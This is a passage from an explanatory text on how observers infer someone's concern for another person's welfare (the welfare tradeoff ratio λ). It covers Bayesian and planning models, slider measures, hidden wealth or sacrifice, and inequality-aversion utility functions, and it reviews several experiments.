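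The size of the amounts matters as well as their ratio. If Ana gives up 40 units so that Ben gains 80, the threshold is still 0.5, but the observer can practically rule out λ = 0, because with β = 0.5 hardly anyone gives up 40 units by mistake. These inferences assume that the observer knows what the gift is worth to each of them, and the observer often doesn't if Ana's circumstances are hidden.

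Instead of inferring λ, an observer could count how often Ana helps. In his dissertation, *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, Qi (2024) used simulated evolution to test when inferring λ is the better strategy. He varied whether agents kept the same partner and whether the payoffs changed from one game to the next. Inferring λ gave agents a unique advantage only when they kept the same partner and the payoffs varied. If the payoffs stay the same, an agent can simply learn which actions work well against each partner. A count of past favours is a poor guide when payoffs vary, because lending a spare umbrella takes far less effort and risk than diving into the sea after someone. Qi also found in experiments that people infer a partner's λ when they keep the same partner and the payoffs vary.

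### What Ana thinks Ben wants

The formula has to use the payoff that Ana expects the other person to get. If she buys Ben a walnut cake without knowing that he hates walnuts, the cake is still evidence that she likes him.

*Reasoning about social choices and social relationships* (Jern and Kemp, 2014) tested whether people take this into account. Ana chooses one of two sweets, and she and Ben both get the one she picks. If she prefers sweet 1 but picks sweet 2, which she thinks Ben prefers, they are probably friends. If she thinks they both prefer sweet 1 and still picks sweet 2, she is giving up her favourite to deprive him of his, and they are probably enemies.

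Each of these stories has four facts: which sweet Ana prefers, which she thinks Ben prefers, whether they are friends, strangers or enemies, and which sweet she picks. Jern and Kemp gave 80 people three of the facts and asked them to judge the fourth, in 22 combinations. Their model describes each relationship by a range of welfare weights, which in terms of λ are positive for friends, negative for enemies, and between −1 and 1 for strangers. Its predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a version that treated all three relationships alike.

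Participants made stronger assumptions than those built into the model. When Ana and Ben were enemies who both liked sweet 1, the model predicted that Ana was equally likely to take it or leave it, because she might care more about spiting Ben than about her own sweet. Participants expected her to take the sweet she liked. Jern and Kemp therefore narrowed the ranges for the weight on the other person's welfare to above 1 for friends, between 0 and 1 for strangers, and between −1 and 0 for enemies. This raised the correlation between the model's predictions and participants' judgments to 0.96, although they had chosen the new ranges after seeing those judgments.

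A relationship can also affect behaviour without changing λ. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), physical effort and discomfort count separately against a joint action, and the discomfort depends on how the people are related. Two colleagues may order separate desserts where a couple would share one, simply because sharing would be awkward.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

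Jern and Kemp told their participants what Ana believed about Ben. An observer in a park usually has to work that out too. Suppose Ben wants to reach either a flower or a tree, and Ana pushes him towards the flower. She is helping if he wants the flower and hindering if he wants the tree, so the observer has to work out what Ben wants before judging Ana.

The two judgments depend on each other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a helper pushes Ben towards his goal with probability 0.9 and towards the other object with probability 0.1, and that a hinderer does the reverse. Ana then pushes Ben towards the flower. If the observer knows nothing about either of them, the probability that Ana is helping stays at 0.5. If Ben's own steps have already made it 80 per cent likely that he wants the flower, the push raises the probability that she is helping to 0.74. If the observer was also 90 per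 cent sure beforehand that Ana is a helper, the push raises the probability that Ben wants the flower from 0.80 to 0.95.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), built this into a full planning model. It has two agents, Small and Large. Small wants to reach an object. Large may want an object too, or it may want to help or hinder Small. In that case its reward is

R(Large) = ρ × expected R(Small) − cost of Large's action

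The number ρ is a welfare weight, positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The formula is the same as Ana's, except that Large's own welfare depends only on the effort of moving.

To calculate Large's reward, the computer first solves Small's MDP for each object Small might want, which gives the probability of each of Small's moves. It uses those probabilities to calculate the reward Small can expect after each action Large might take. It then solves Large's MDP and applies the softmax rule to Large's actions. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination of goals is, given what both agents did, and sums over Small's possible goals to get the probability that Large is helping.

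This could go on forever, with Small planning around Large's plans for Small. Ullman and colleagues prevented that by assuming that Small ignores Large's goals and expects Large to move at random, with a preference for moves that take little effort.

### Twenty adults and a boulder

The researchers tested the model against the judgments of 20 adults, using 24 scenarios in a small maze with a flower and a tree. Half the scenarios also had a boulder. Large could push the boulder and Small, and its moves always worked, while Small could push nothing and about 40 per cent of its moves failed. Each scenario was shown at four lengths, making 96 clips. After each clip, participants judged whether Large wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping Small or was hindering Small, and said how confident they were.

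Helping took many forms. In one scenario, Large moves the boulder out of Small's way, waits for Small to come through, then pushes Small onto the flower and leaves it there. In others, Large just steps aside. An observer who relies on how helping looks should have difficulty with such variety.

To check this, the researchers built a rival model that used ten visual cues and no planning. The cues included how far Large had just moved, how close it was to each object and to Small, and how close Small was to each object. The researchers fitted the weights on these cues to people's answers. These are the correlations between each model and those answers:

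| Judgment | Planning model | Cue model |
|---|---|---|
| All goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Large wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Large wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Large is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Large is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping or hindering, given that it is one of them | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Overall, the planning model was only slightly better than the cue model, and it was worse at recognising that Large wanted an object. Both models were equally good at detecting whether Large had a social goal, at 0.84, probably because a Large that moves away from both objects is likely to be interested in Small. But the cue model often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. In one scenario, Large wanders over both objects and then blocks Small's path. People and the planning model quickly identified this as hindering. Eight frames later, the cue model still did not clearly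 favour either helping or hindering.

The cue model also did badly in new surroundings. When the researchers fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's answers fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, the correlation was 0.36. A record of the student's walks to the food trucks has the same weakness, since it is little help once someone builds a fence.

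The comparison was not entirely fair to the cue model. None of its ten cues recorded whether Small was moving closer to an object or further away, which seems an obvious cue for judging whether someone is helping. The researchers also chose the planning model's range of reward values partly because it fitted the clips well. A better list of cues might have narrowed the gap, though the cue model would still need new weights whenever the scenery changed.

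By the end of the full clips, people's judgements and the planning model's inferences favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios, and in the remaining one both were close to undecided. They differed more often earlier in the clips. In one scenario, Small is about to enter the room with the flower when Large comes up from below, pushes Small one step in the right direction and then goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because Small was nearly there anyway and Large could have avoided the effort of pushing.

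It is easy to sympathise with the participants, because we thank people who hold doors we could have opened ourselves. In the model, an action counts as help only if it improves Small's prospects enough to justify the effort, so the model misses help that is mostly a gesture. For a similar reason, it can't explain why people help with a hopeless cause. If Small has no realistic chance of reaching the flower, a helper in the model has no reason to act. Ullman and colleagues suggest letting the helper care about the other agent's prospects from its current position (its value function) as well as the reward that agent receives.

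Participants said whether Large was helping, but not how much it cared, and the model averaged over values of ρ from 1 to 9. The results therefore support the idea that people infer the sign of a welfare weight from movement, but don't show that people can infer its size.

### Measuring λ directly

A researcher can measure someone's λ by offering them choices. If Ana must choose between $5 for herself and $10 for Ben, her answer shows only whether her λ is above or below 0.5, so the researcher needs more questions with other thresholds. Qi and colleagues calculate that it takes nine such questions to place a λ between −2 and 3 to within 0.5, and 49 to place it to within 0.1.

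In *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues, 2023), students in California and Buenos Aires each made 60 hypothetical choices about their closest same-sex friend and the same 60 about an acquaintance. In one series of ten, the student chose between $75 for the friend and an amount for themselves that ranged up to $109. A student who gives up $34 so that the friend gets $75, but keeps $49 when offered that instead, has a λ between 0.45 and 0.65, and the researchers recorded the midpoint, 0.55.

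This method also shows whether λ is a sensible thing to measure. If someone keeps $49 but then passes up $64 for the same friend, no single λ can explain both answers. The Californian students' answers were consistent throughout 83 to 88 per cent of the ten-question series, and the Argentine students' throughout about 69 per cent. Random answers would be consistent in about 1 per cent. Shuffling the questions made little difference, so the students were not just following a pattern down the page.

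Qi and colleagues wanted to get the answer from a single response. They designed the Lambda Slider, which Ana can drag to any position x from −2 to 2. As she moves it, both payoffs change:

own payoff = 70 − 11.25 × x²

other's payoff = 50 + 22.5 × x

In the middle, moving the slider to the right helps Ben at almost no cost to Ana. The further she goes, the more she has to give up for each extra unit he gets, and at position x that price is exactly x. She should therefore stop when the price equals her λ. The algebra confirms this, because her utility works out as −11.25 × (x − λ)² plus terms that don't depend on x, and it is highest at x = λ. Here are some positions, with the resulting utility for two values of λ:

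| Slider position | Ana gets | Ben gets | Utility if λ = 0.5 | Utility if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58.75 | 27.50 | 72.5 | 86.3 |
| 0 | 70.00 | 50.00 | 95.0 | 120.0 |
| 0.5 | 67.19 | 61.25 | **97.8** | 128.4 |
| 1 | 58.75 | 72.50 | 95.0 | **131.3** |
| 2 | 25.00 | 95.00 | 72.5 | 120.0 |

In the first test, 30 people each named ten people they knew, from family to adversaries, and used the slider twice for each. The two answers correlated at 0.86. An older measure with six sliders reached 0.95, and the researchers estimate that averaging three answers on the newer slider would do about as well.

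A second experiment, with 16 people, tested whether people were choosing a value of λ or just a position on the slider, which ran from mean to nice. They could have ignored the payoffs and set it three-quarters of the way along for anyone they quite liked. The researchers shifted the slider's range so that each λ appeared at a different place on the screen. People mostly moved their answers to match, and the data strongly favoured the explanation based on λ.

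All these payoffs were imaginary. To test whether the answers predict real generosity, the researchers asked 76 people to use the slider for a victim of the 2023 Maui wildfires, then to divide a real $2 between themselves and a relief fund. The correlation between λ and the donation was 0.45, which is respectable for one response, though λ accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in donations.

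The measure is also biased. Many people stopped the slider at 0.67, where both people get 65 units. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that the participant always ended up with more than the other person, the average position was 1.04, compared with 0.08 when the other person always ended up with more. λ should not depend on who is ahead, so a single reading must also reflect a dislike of inequality, which needs its own term in the utility function.

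### Whether λ stays the same

A person's λ depends on whose welfare is at stake. On the slider, the average was 0.86 for the person each participant felt closest to and −0.86 for the person they felt most distant from. The negative value means that participants were willing on average, at least hypothetically, to lose 86 cents to take a dollar from that distant person.

Delton and colleagues found an average λ of 0.62 for friends and 0.34 for acquaintances among Californian students, and 0.75 and 0.50 among Argentine students. The weight that best explained what Jern and Kemp's participants expected of friends was above 1, much higher than either group's average for friends. The studies used different people and different stakes, so the comparison is loose, but people may expect more of a friend than most friends would give.

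The gap between friends and acquaintances isn't universal. Delton and colleagues also questioned 73 members of the Shuar, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and found an average λ of about 0.45 for friends, acquaintances and siblings alike. Shuar communities are small and many members are related, so acquaintances there are less likely to be near-strangers than acquaintances at a large university.

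Researchers often describe the decline with social distance by a simple curve:

v = V₀ / (1 + k × N)

Here v is how much someone will give up for a person at distance N, where 1 is a spouse or child and 100 is a stranger. V₀ is the starting amount, and k is how quickly generosity falls with distance. With k = 0.05, people will give up half of V₀ for someone at distance 20 and a sixth of it for a stranger. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (2023) reports that this shape holds across many cultures, and that people known for extraordinary acts of altruism value the welfare of socially distant people more than others do.

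So an observer who has learned Ana's λ for Ben cannot assume that it applies to Carla. But some people are more generous than others in general, and this difference lasts. Psychologists measure this general generosity as social value orientation, which is much like λ towards an unnamed person. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) tested 156 German students twice, two weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.66 between their two scores. *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* (2021) found a correlation of 0.89 after a year, but with only 51 people.

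The formula also implies that λ does not depend on the stakes. If Ana would give up $5 for Ben to gain $10, she should also give up $5,000 for him to gain $10,000. This seems about right over a modest range. In Delton and colleagues' six series, the amounts offered to the other person ranged from $19 to $75, and the values of λ agreed closely across series.

Over a wider range of stakes, generosity tends to fall as the stakes rise. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In the dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. Higher stakes reduced giving slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the effect was larger in studies that compared very different stakes.

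The average may also understate the effect within each person. Most studies give each participant only one stake, so participants can't tell whether a kind act is relatively cheap. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (2016), the same people faced both low and high stakes, and some cooperated only when it was relatively cheap. Their choices at high stakes matched the choices they made when they had no other stake to compare, while their choices at low stakes matched less closely.

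Stakes matter more when the other person is socially distant. *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs* (2019) reports that large shared rewards lose a greater proportion of their value than small ones as social distance grows, and *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* (2017) reports the same. So an observer who estimates Ana's λ from the lunches she buys for an acquaintance will probably overestimate how willing she would be to give the same person a month's salary if asked.

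## Judging generosity when the giver's circumstances are hidden

Ana's λ was easy to estimate because the observer knew what she gave up and what Ben gained. But observers often see only the gift. If Ana gives Ben $20, it may have been all her money or a small part of it, and she may or may not have known that he needed it.

The same problem arises with harm. *Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) gives the example of a woman who grabs your scarf. You will be angry if she uses it to wipe tomato juice off her face, but less angry, or not angry at all, if she uses it to stop her child's wound from bleeding. The scarf is stained either way, but only in the first case has she put a trivial benefit to herself above your property.

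### When the payoffs are visible

Quillien and colleagues tested how well people estimate λ when they can see all the payoffs. They asked participants to imagine ten acquaintances, each of whom had made two choices between a sum for themselves and a sum for the participant. After seeing both choices, the participant estimated how likely that acquaintance was to give in five new choices. The money was imaginary, and participants knew that a computer had generated the acquaintances.

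Five of the acquaintances gave both times and five took both times. The researchers chose the amounts so that the totals hardly differed within each group. Every giver gave up $14 in all so that the participant could have about $125, and every taker gained $60 while the participant missed out on $35. Here are two of each:

| Acquaintance | First choice | Second choice | λ, if they never make mistakes | Model's estimate of λ |
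|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gave $29 instead of taking $29 | Gave $96 instead of losing $15 | Above 1 | 1.53 |
| E | Gave $35 instead of taking $5 | Gave $90 instead of taking $9 | Above 0.14 | 1.04 |
| F | Took $50 instead of giving $29 | Took $10 instead of giving $6 | Below 1.67 | 0.36 |
| J | Took $1 instead of giving $35 | Took $59 instead of giving nothing | Below 0.03 | −0.49 |

The estimates come from an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the evidence, given its assumptions. It assumes that each acquaintance maximises the usual sum, own payoff + λ × other's payoff, but slightly misjudges the ratio of the two payoffs. This error replaces the softmax rule. The prior for λ is a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.01.

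If the errors are small, the estimates are easy to reproduce. A's choices rule out nearly all values below 1, and the remaining part of the bell curve has a median of about 1.5. E's choices rule out only values below 0.14, which leaves a median of about 1.0. E gets a high estimate for two easy favours mostly because the prior already allowed for generous acquaintances.

To predict a new choice, the model averages over the remaining values of λ. Suppose the acquaintance can take $27 or give the participant $30, so giving requires λ above 0.9. Ignoring errors, A is certain to give, and E gives with probability of about 0.56.

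Participants' average predictions correlated with the model's at 0.978 among 63 people recruited online and 0.988 among 67 students. For a typical individual in the online group, the correlation was 0.86. Participants' predictions followed the estimated λ even among acquaintances with the same dollar totals, such as A and E, so they were not merely adding up the dollars. But they treated givers and takers as slightly more different than the model did, and avoided probabilities near 0 and 100 per cent.

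The researchers had planned to use a prior based on how people play such games themselves, but it fitted less well. They took its replacement from a separate task, in which the students predicted the choices of acquaintances they knew nothing about. Choosing between two priors leaves much less room for tuning than fitting one to the main results, so the high correlations are fairly convincing.

Participants were also angrier at takers with a lower estimated λ, although every taker had gained $60 and cost them $35. Gratitude depended mainly on whether the acquaintance had given at all. More than half the gratitude ratings for givers were at the top of the scale, which left little room for gratitude to vary between givers.

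### When the giver's wealth is hidden

When someone shares money, the sacrifice depends on how much they started with, and people seem to care about this a good deal. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) let people choose who would share real money with them. One candidate had earlier given away $0.50 out of $2.50, and the other $0.25 out of $0.50. When the candidates' wealth was likely to stay the same, the richer one had the higher expected gift ($0.46 against $0.35), but 57 per cent of those with a preference picked the poorer one, which was not reliably more than half. When wealth had an even chance of changing, the poorer candidate had the higher expected gift, and 86 per cent picked that one.

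They had good reason to look at the share, because about 90 per cent of the givers gave the same share in both rounds.

Raihani and Barclay showed participants how much each candidate had, but Horner, Btesh and colleagues (2026), in *When giving more makes you look worse*, sometimes hid it. Their 129 participants saw a raffle machine with ten balls, some worth $20 to the giver and the others worth $100. The giver drew a ball and decided how much of the money to give the participant, who then rated from 1 to 7 how much the giver cared about them. Each participant judged 24 gifts, half from givers with $20 and half from givers with $100. The givers gave 0, 15, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what they had. Participants saw the dollar amount of each gift, but for half the gifts they did not see which ball the giver had drawn.

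In the researchers' model, a giver with an endowment E chooses a gift by the softmax rule, using the utility

U = f(E − gift) + λ × f(gift)

where f converts money into welfare. The researchers had planned to count every dollar equally. In that case a giver would do best to keep everything if λ was below 1 and hand over everything if it was above 1, so an even split would usually look like a mistake. After seeing the data they switched to a logarithm, which makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before, and the model fitted better. Leaving out a constant that they added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the best share to give is

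gift / E = λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the giver gives half, and with λ = 1/3 a quarter, whether the endowment is $20 or $100. An observer who can't see the endowment has to consider both possibilities and add them up:

P(λ | gift) ∝ P(λ) × Σ P(E) × P(gift | λ, E)

### Why $25 can look worse than $20

Someone who gives $20 may have drawn a $20 ball and given everything, or drawn a $100 ball and given a fifth, but someone who gives $25 must have drawn a $100 ball and kept $75.

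Some made-up probabilities show how this affects the estimate. Suppose that half of all givers have a high λ and half have a low one. A high-λ giver gives everything with probability 0.30, a quarter with probability 0.10 and a fifth with probability 0.10. For a low-λ giver, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.20. If the two kinds of ball are equally common, a high-λ giver gives $20 with probability 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, and a low-λ giver does so with probability 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.11. After a $20 gift, the probability that λ is high is therefore 0.20 / 0.31, or 0.65. Only a rich giver could have given $25, so after a $25 gift the probability that λ is high is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33.

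The answer for $20 depends on how common the $100 balls are, while the answer for $25 does not:

| Probability of drawing $100 | High λ, after a $20 gift | High λ, after a $25 gift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Participants showed the same reversal. When they couldn't see the endowment, they rated givers of $25 as caring less than givers of $20. The drop was modest but reliable, and it disappeared when they could see the endowment. A rule that more money always means more concern cannot produce this drop. The design may have exaggerated it a little, because whenever the endowment was visible, only poor givers gave exactly $20, and attentive participants could have noticed this pattern.

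Across all conditions, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96, but Horner and colleagues fitted eleven numbers to those same ratings, so this is a weaker test than the one with the ten acquaintances. One of those numbers, the mean λ of the prior, was oddly negative at −0.55, as if participants expected the average giver to wish them harm. The researchers suspect a quirk of the fitting, since a version with a positive mean did almost as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which gifts look more generous than about the exact λ that people infer from them.

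People also gave too little weight to the odds, which psychologists call base-rate neglect and which is common in other kinds of judgment too. For some participants, eight of the ten balls were worth $100, and for the others only two were. The model fitted the ratings best when it assumed that the first group treated the probability that the giver was rich as 0.61 instead of 0.80, and the second treated it as 0.41 instead of 0.20. With the made-up numbers in the table, this would shrink the difference between the two groups' estimates after a $20 gift from 0.36 to 0.12. In the experiment, the two groups' ratings did not reliably differ when the endowment was hidden.

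The reversal occurs because the giver can have only $20 or $100. Horner and colleagues do not claim that larger gifts generally look worse. Suppose the machine also held $25 balls, and all three kinds were equally common. A $25 gift could then be everything the giver had, and the probability of a high λ after such a gift would rise from 0.33 to 0.65. When wealth varies smoothly, one more dollar in a gift rarely reveals so much about the giver's wealth.

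### When the sacrifice is hidden

What people sacrifice to help others is often harder to see when they give something other than money. Suppose Ben asks Ana to help him on Saturday. Her help would add 8 units to his welfare and take 1 unit from hers if she is free, or 6 if she has plans. She refuses without saying why.

As before, suppose that λ is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1 and that β = 0.5. If the observer knew that Ana was free, the probability that she doesn't care about Ben at all would be 0.75. If the observer knew that she had plans, it would be 0.49. Now suppose the observer doesn't know which is true and initially thinks the two equally likely. People with plans refuse more often, so Ana's refusal raises the probability that she had plans from 0.50 to 0.70. The observer should therefore weight 0.49 by 0.70 and 0.75 by 0.30, which gives 0.57.

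Children seem to follow some of this logic. In *Not So Innocent*, children judged two agents who refused to help, one more competent than the other. They preferred the competent one but thought the less competent one was nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it. Radovanovic, Onyshko and colleagues (2022), in *Not just if, but how much*, found that both adults and children consider how much the giver sacrificed and how much the recipient needed the gift, though children considered the sacrifice less consistently than the need.

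### What the giver knew

Quillien and colleagues mention a host who serves a dish containing something you are allergic to. The host may not care about you, may have forgotten your allergy, or may never have known about it. An observer who knows the price of every ingredient still can't tell which explanation is right.

Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, built a model for this kind of uncertainty. They were interested in people who take others into account while choosing something for themselves, such as a colleague who gets to the snacks first. The model replaces the other person's payoff with the payoff the chooser expects, given what the chooser believes:

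U = own payoff + λ × expected payoff of the other

Suppose a box holds two brownies and two cupcakes. Ana takes two, and Ben gets the other two. Each of them values their favourite treat at 3 units and the other kind at 1, and a second treat of the same kind is worth half as much as the first. Ana prefers brownies. These are made-up values:

| Ana takes | Ana gets | Ben gets, on average, if she doesn't know his favourite | Ben gets, if she knows he prefers cupcakes |
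|---|---|---|---|
| Both brownies | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| One of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both cupcakes | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

If Ana doesn't know what Ben likes, taking one of each lowers her payoff by 0.5 and raises his expected payoff by 1, so it suggests that her λ is above 0.5. If she knows that he prefers cupcakes, taking both brownies is best for both of them, and taking one of each doesn't help him.

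The 40 people in the first experiment judged such choices in the same way. They saw leaving one of each as considerate if the chooser didn't know the other person's taste, but as a sign of not caring if the chooser did. Psychologists had already found that people think it considerate to leave others a choice, and the model explains why that is usually so and when it isn't.

The explanation works only if the second brownie is worth less than the first. If both were worth the same, Ben's expected payoff would be 4 whatever Ana took, and we couldn't infer anything from her choice about how much she cared about someone whose tastes she didn't know. Davis and colleagues added this assumption after noticing the problem in an early version of the model.

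The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.89. In a second experiment, participants learned what the chooser had seen the other person buy on earlier visits to a bakery, and the correlation was 0.87. In a third, the chooser knew only what colleagues usually liked, not which colleague would come next, and the correlation was 0.91. Simpler models did worse. In the bakery experiment, the correlation was 0.58 for a model based only on how much the chooser sacrificed and 0.01 for one based only on how much the other person got.

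Davis and colleagues also reversed the question by telling 40 people how much the chooser cared about the other person and asking what the chooser knew. If a caring person who likes burgers takes both burgers and leaves two veggie wraps, she probably believes that the other person prefers wraps. If a selfish person does the same, we learn almost nothing about what she believes. The correlation here was 0.91, but it fell to 0.56 without the assumption that people who care about others are more likely to know what those others like. That assumption might not hold for hostile choosers, since an enemy might study someone's tastes just as closely, but all the choosers in the study were somewhere between indifferent and kind.

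An earlier version of the model, in Davis, Carlson and colleagues' *Reasoning about social attitudes with uncertain beliefs* (2021), also worked for predicting what someone would do, given how much they cared about others.

### Inferring generosity and circumstances together

The same procedure covers wealth, sacrifice and knowledge. The observer lists the circumstances that could have changed the decision, gives each combination c a prior probability, and infers them together with λ:

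P(λ, c | action) ∝ P(action | λ, c) × P(c | λ) × P(λ)

Adding up the results over all the combinations gives the posterior for λ alone.

Assuming that the giver had the average endowment can mislead an observer. If $20 and $100 balls are equally common, the average is $60, which no giver has. With that assumption, a $20 gift would look like a third of the giver's money and a $25 gift would look like a larger share, so the observer would conclude that the giver of $25 was more generous.

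The term P(c | λ) allows circumstances to depend on generosity, as knowledge does in the burger experiment. Horner and colleagues assumed that wealth does not depend on generosity, which is reasonable when a raffle decides who is rich. Consistent with this, Raihani and Barclay found that rich and poor givers were about equally likely to give half, but they had assigned the wealth themselves. The result might differ for people who became rich in other ways.

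Most of these experiments asked about only one unknown at a time. Participants rated how much the raffle winners cared, but not how rich they were. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* tests joint inference more directly, although it concerns how close two people are, not λ. In one experiment, 120 people read stories such as one about a pair who bite from the same burrito, but were not told whether a knife was within reach. They inferred that the pair were close and that a knife would have been hard to get. They inferred less closeness if the pair badly wanted the burrito, because hunger could also explain the sharing. The model's predictions for this experiment and a related one correlated with people's judgments at about 0.99.

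Outside a laboratory, someone has to list the options people had. In the burrito study, a language model generated the other things the pair could have done and scored each for effort and awkwardness. An observer who leaves out a circumstance will attribute its effects to λ, and so may mistake a busy friend for an indifferent one.

The right additional observations can help separate the two. In *Children seek out observations that can reveal a partner's generosity* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Quillien and Ruggeri, 2026), 97 children aged 6 to 12 chose which of a partner's decisions to see. They mostly chose decisions that would reveal more about the partner's λ but, like the adults with the raffle machine, gave too little weight to what they already knew.

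We could learn more about Ana by seeing what she does when Ben asks for the same help on a day when she is obviously free. If she refuses again, the probability that she doesn't care about him rises from 0.57 to 0.85. If she helps, it falls to 0.36, and the probability that she really had plans on Saturday rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

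## Telling concern for others from fairness, reputation and social custom

Suppose Ana finds $10 while out walking with Ben and gives him $5. An observer can see what she gave up and what he gained, but not why she shared. She may want Ben to be better off, or she may feel uncomfortable having more than he does. She may want a friend who is watching to think well of her. Or splitting a find may be the custom where she lives.

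If the observer's model has only one term for other people, λ, its estimate of λ combines all of these motives. This does little harm if the observer only wants to predict what Ana will do the next time she finds $10 with the same people present. But the estimate goes wrong when the situation changes. If she shared because she disliked being ahead, she will have no reason to give Ben anything once he is richer than she is. If she shared because the friend was watching, she may keep the money when nobody is looking.

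### Altruism, envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that contains no concern for the other person's payoff as such, only a dislike of inequality:

U = own − e × max(other − own, 0) − g × max(own − other, 0)

Here max(x, 0) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so only one penalty applies at a time. The number e is the strength of envy, the dislike of being behind, and g is the strength of guilt, the dislike of being ahead. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that "guilt" is a loose name, because the penalty applies to anyone who has more, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

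An observer cannot tell whether Ana feels guilt or altruism by watching her divide a fixed sum. Suppose she keeps x of the $10, where x is at least 5. If she is an altruist with λ = 0.5, her utility is x + 0.5 × (10 − x), or 0.5x + 5. If she cares nothing for Ben's payoff but has g = 0.25, she is ahead by 2x − 10, and her utility is x − 0.25 × (2x − 10), or 0.5x + 2.5. The two utilities differ only by a constant, so the softmax rule gives every split the same relative probability in both cases. Each dollar she gives Ben makes him a dollar richer and also shrinks the gap by two, so the observer cannot tell which effect she wanted. Only options that give Ben more than half would help distinguish the two motives.

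The motives come apart when the total can change. This table shows the probability that three versions of Ana pick the first option in each pair, with β = 1:

| Choice | Altruism (λ = 0.5) | Guilt (g = 0.25) | Envy (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each, or $7 for Ana and $3 for Ben | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| $5 for Ana and $9 for Ben, or $5 each | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

In 2002 Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin wrote a more general function, in which the weight on the other person depends on who is ahead:

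U = (1 − w) × own + w × other

The weight w can have one value when Ana is ahead of Ben and another when she is behind. If both values are ½, she cares only about the total, which *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes as the utilitarian case. Fehr and Schmidt's function is the case where w is g when she is ahead and −e when she is behind. Using a single λ assumes that w is λ / (1 + λ) in both positions. But the averages from Qi and colleagues' slider experiments correspond to weights of about 0.51 for people who were always ahead and 0.07 for people who were always behind, which suggests that w depends on position.

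It is tempting to go further and estimate altruism, envy and guilt separately. Suppose the observer has learned that Ana's w is 0.4 when she is ahead and 0.1 when she is behind. If v is her altruism, the weight she puts on Ben's payoff in either position, then w is v + g when she is ahead and v − e when she is behind. Several combinations fit:

| Altruism (v) | Guilt (g) | Envy (e) | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
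|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

These three people would make the same choices in every two-person game. The observer can learn how much Ben's payoff matters to Ana in each position, but can't tell from choices alone which row describes her, unless her utility is curved in a way that affects the motives differently.

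### Random payoffs and 526 utility functions

Stanley and colleagues tried to estimate all of these motives together. In their games, one player chooses between two options, each of which gives points to both players. The other player has no say but predicts the choice. In their main experiment, every payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games.

In the model, the predictor is a Bayesian observer with a bell-shaped prior over the chooser's weights. In a simulation with 945 pairs of players, the predictors' estimates of the choosers' altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values after 24 rounds.

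To see whether people learn in this way, the researchers asked 83 participants to predict the choices of four programmed characters. One weighted both payoffs equally, one was selfish, one tried to beat the other player, and one avoided points for itself. Participants watched a character choose and then predicted its choice in another game, without ever learning whether they were right. The researchers compared several models of the participants' predictions, using a score that rises when a model gives a low probability to what people actually predicted:

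| Model of the participant | Total error |
|---|---|
| Updates beliefs along continuous scales | 5,811 |
| Sorts characters into a few types (best version) | about 8,470 |
| Has prior beliefs but never learns | 10,684 |
| Uses only the character's last choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses | 13,272 |

The "few types" row shows the best of more than 15,000 ways of dividing people into three to six types. People therefore seem to place others on a scale from selfish to generous rather than simply judging them good or bad. This test involved only two weights, self-interest and altruism, so it does not show that people track envy and guilt in the same way.

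The second experiment had 73 students playing one another in groups of four to eight. They took turns choosing and predicting, had eight seconds for each response, and gave about 120 responses each. The researchers then fitted 526 utility functions, which they had generated by switching 17 features on and off, and ranked them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). This score rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and a difference of 10 points conventionally counts as decisive. The best function had seven parameters:

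U = s × (own gain)^p + v × (other's gain)^q − e × (shortfall)^r − g × (lead)^r

Gains are measured relative to the other option. The shortfall is how far the option would leave the chooser behind, and the lead is how far it would leave them ahead. The number s is self-interest, and the exponents p, q and r let each term grow faster or slower than the payoffs.

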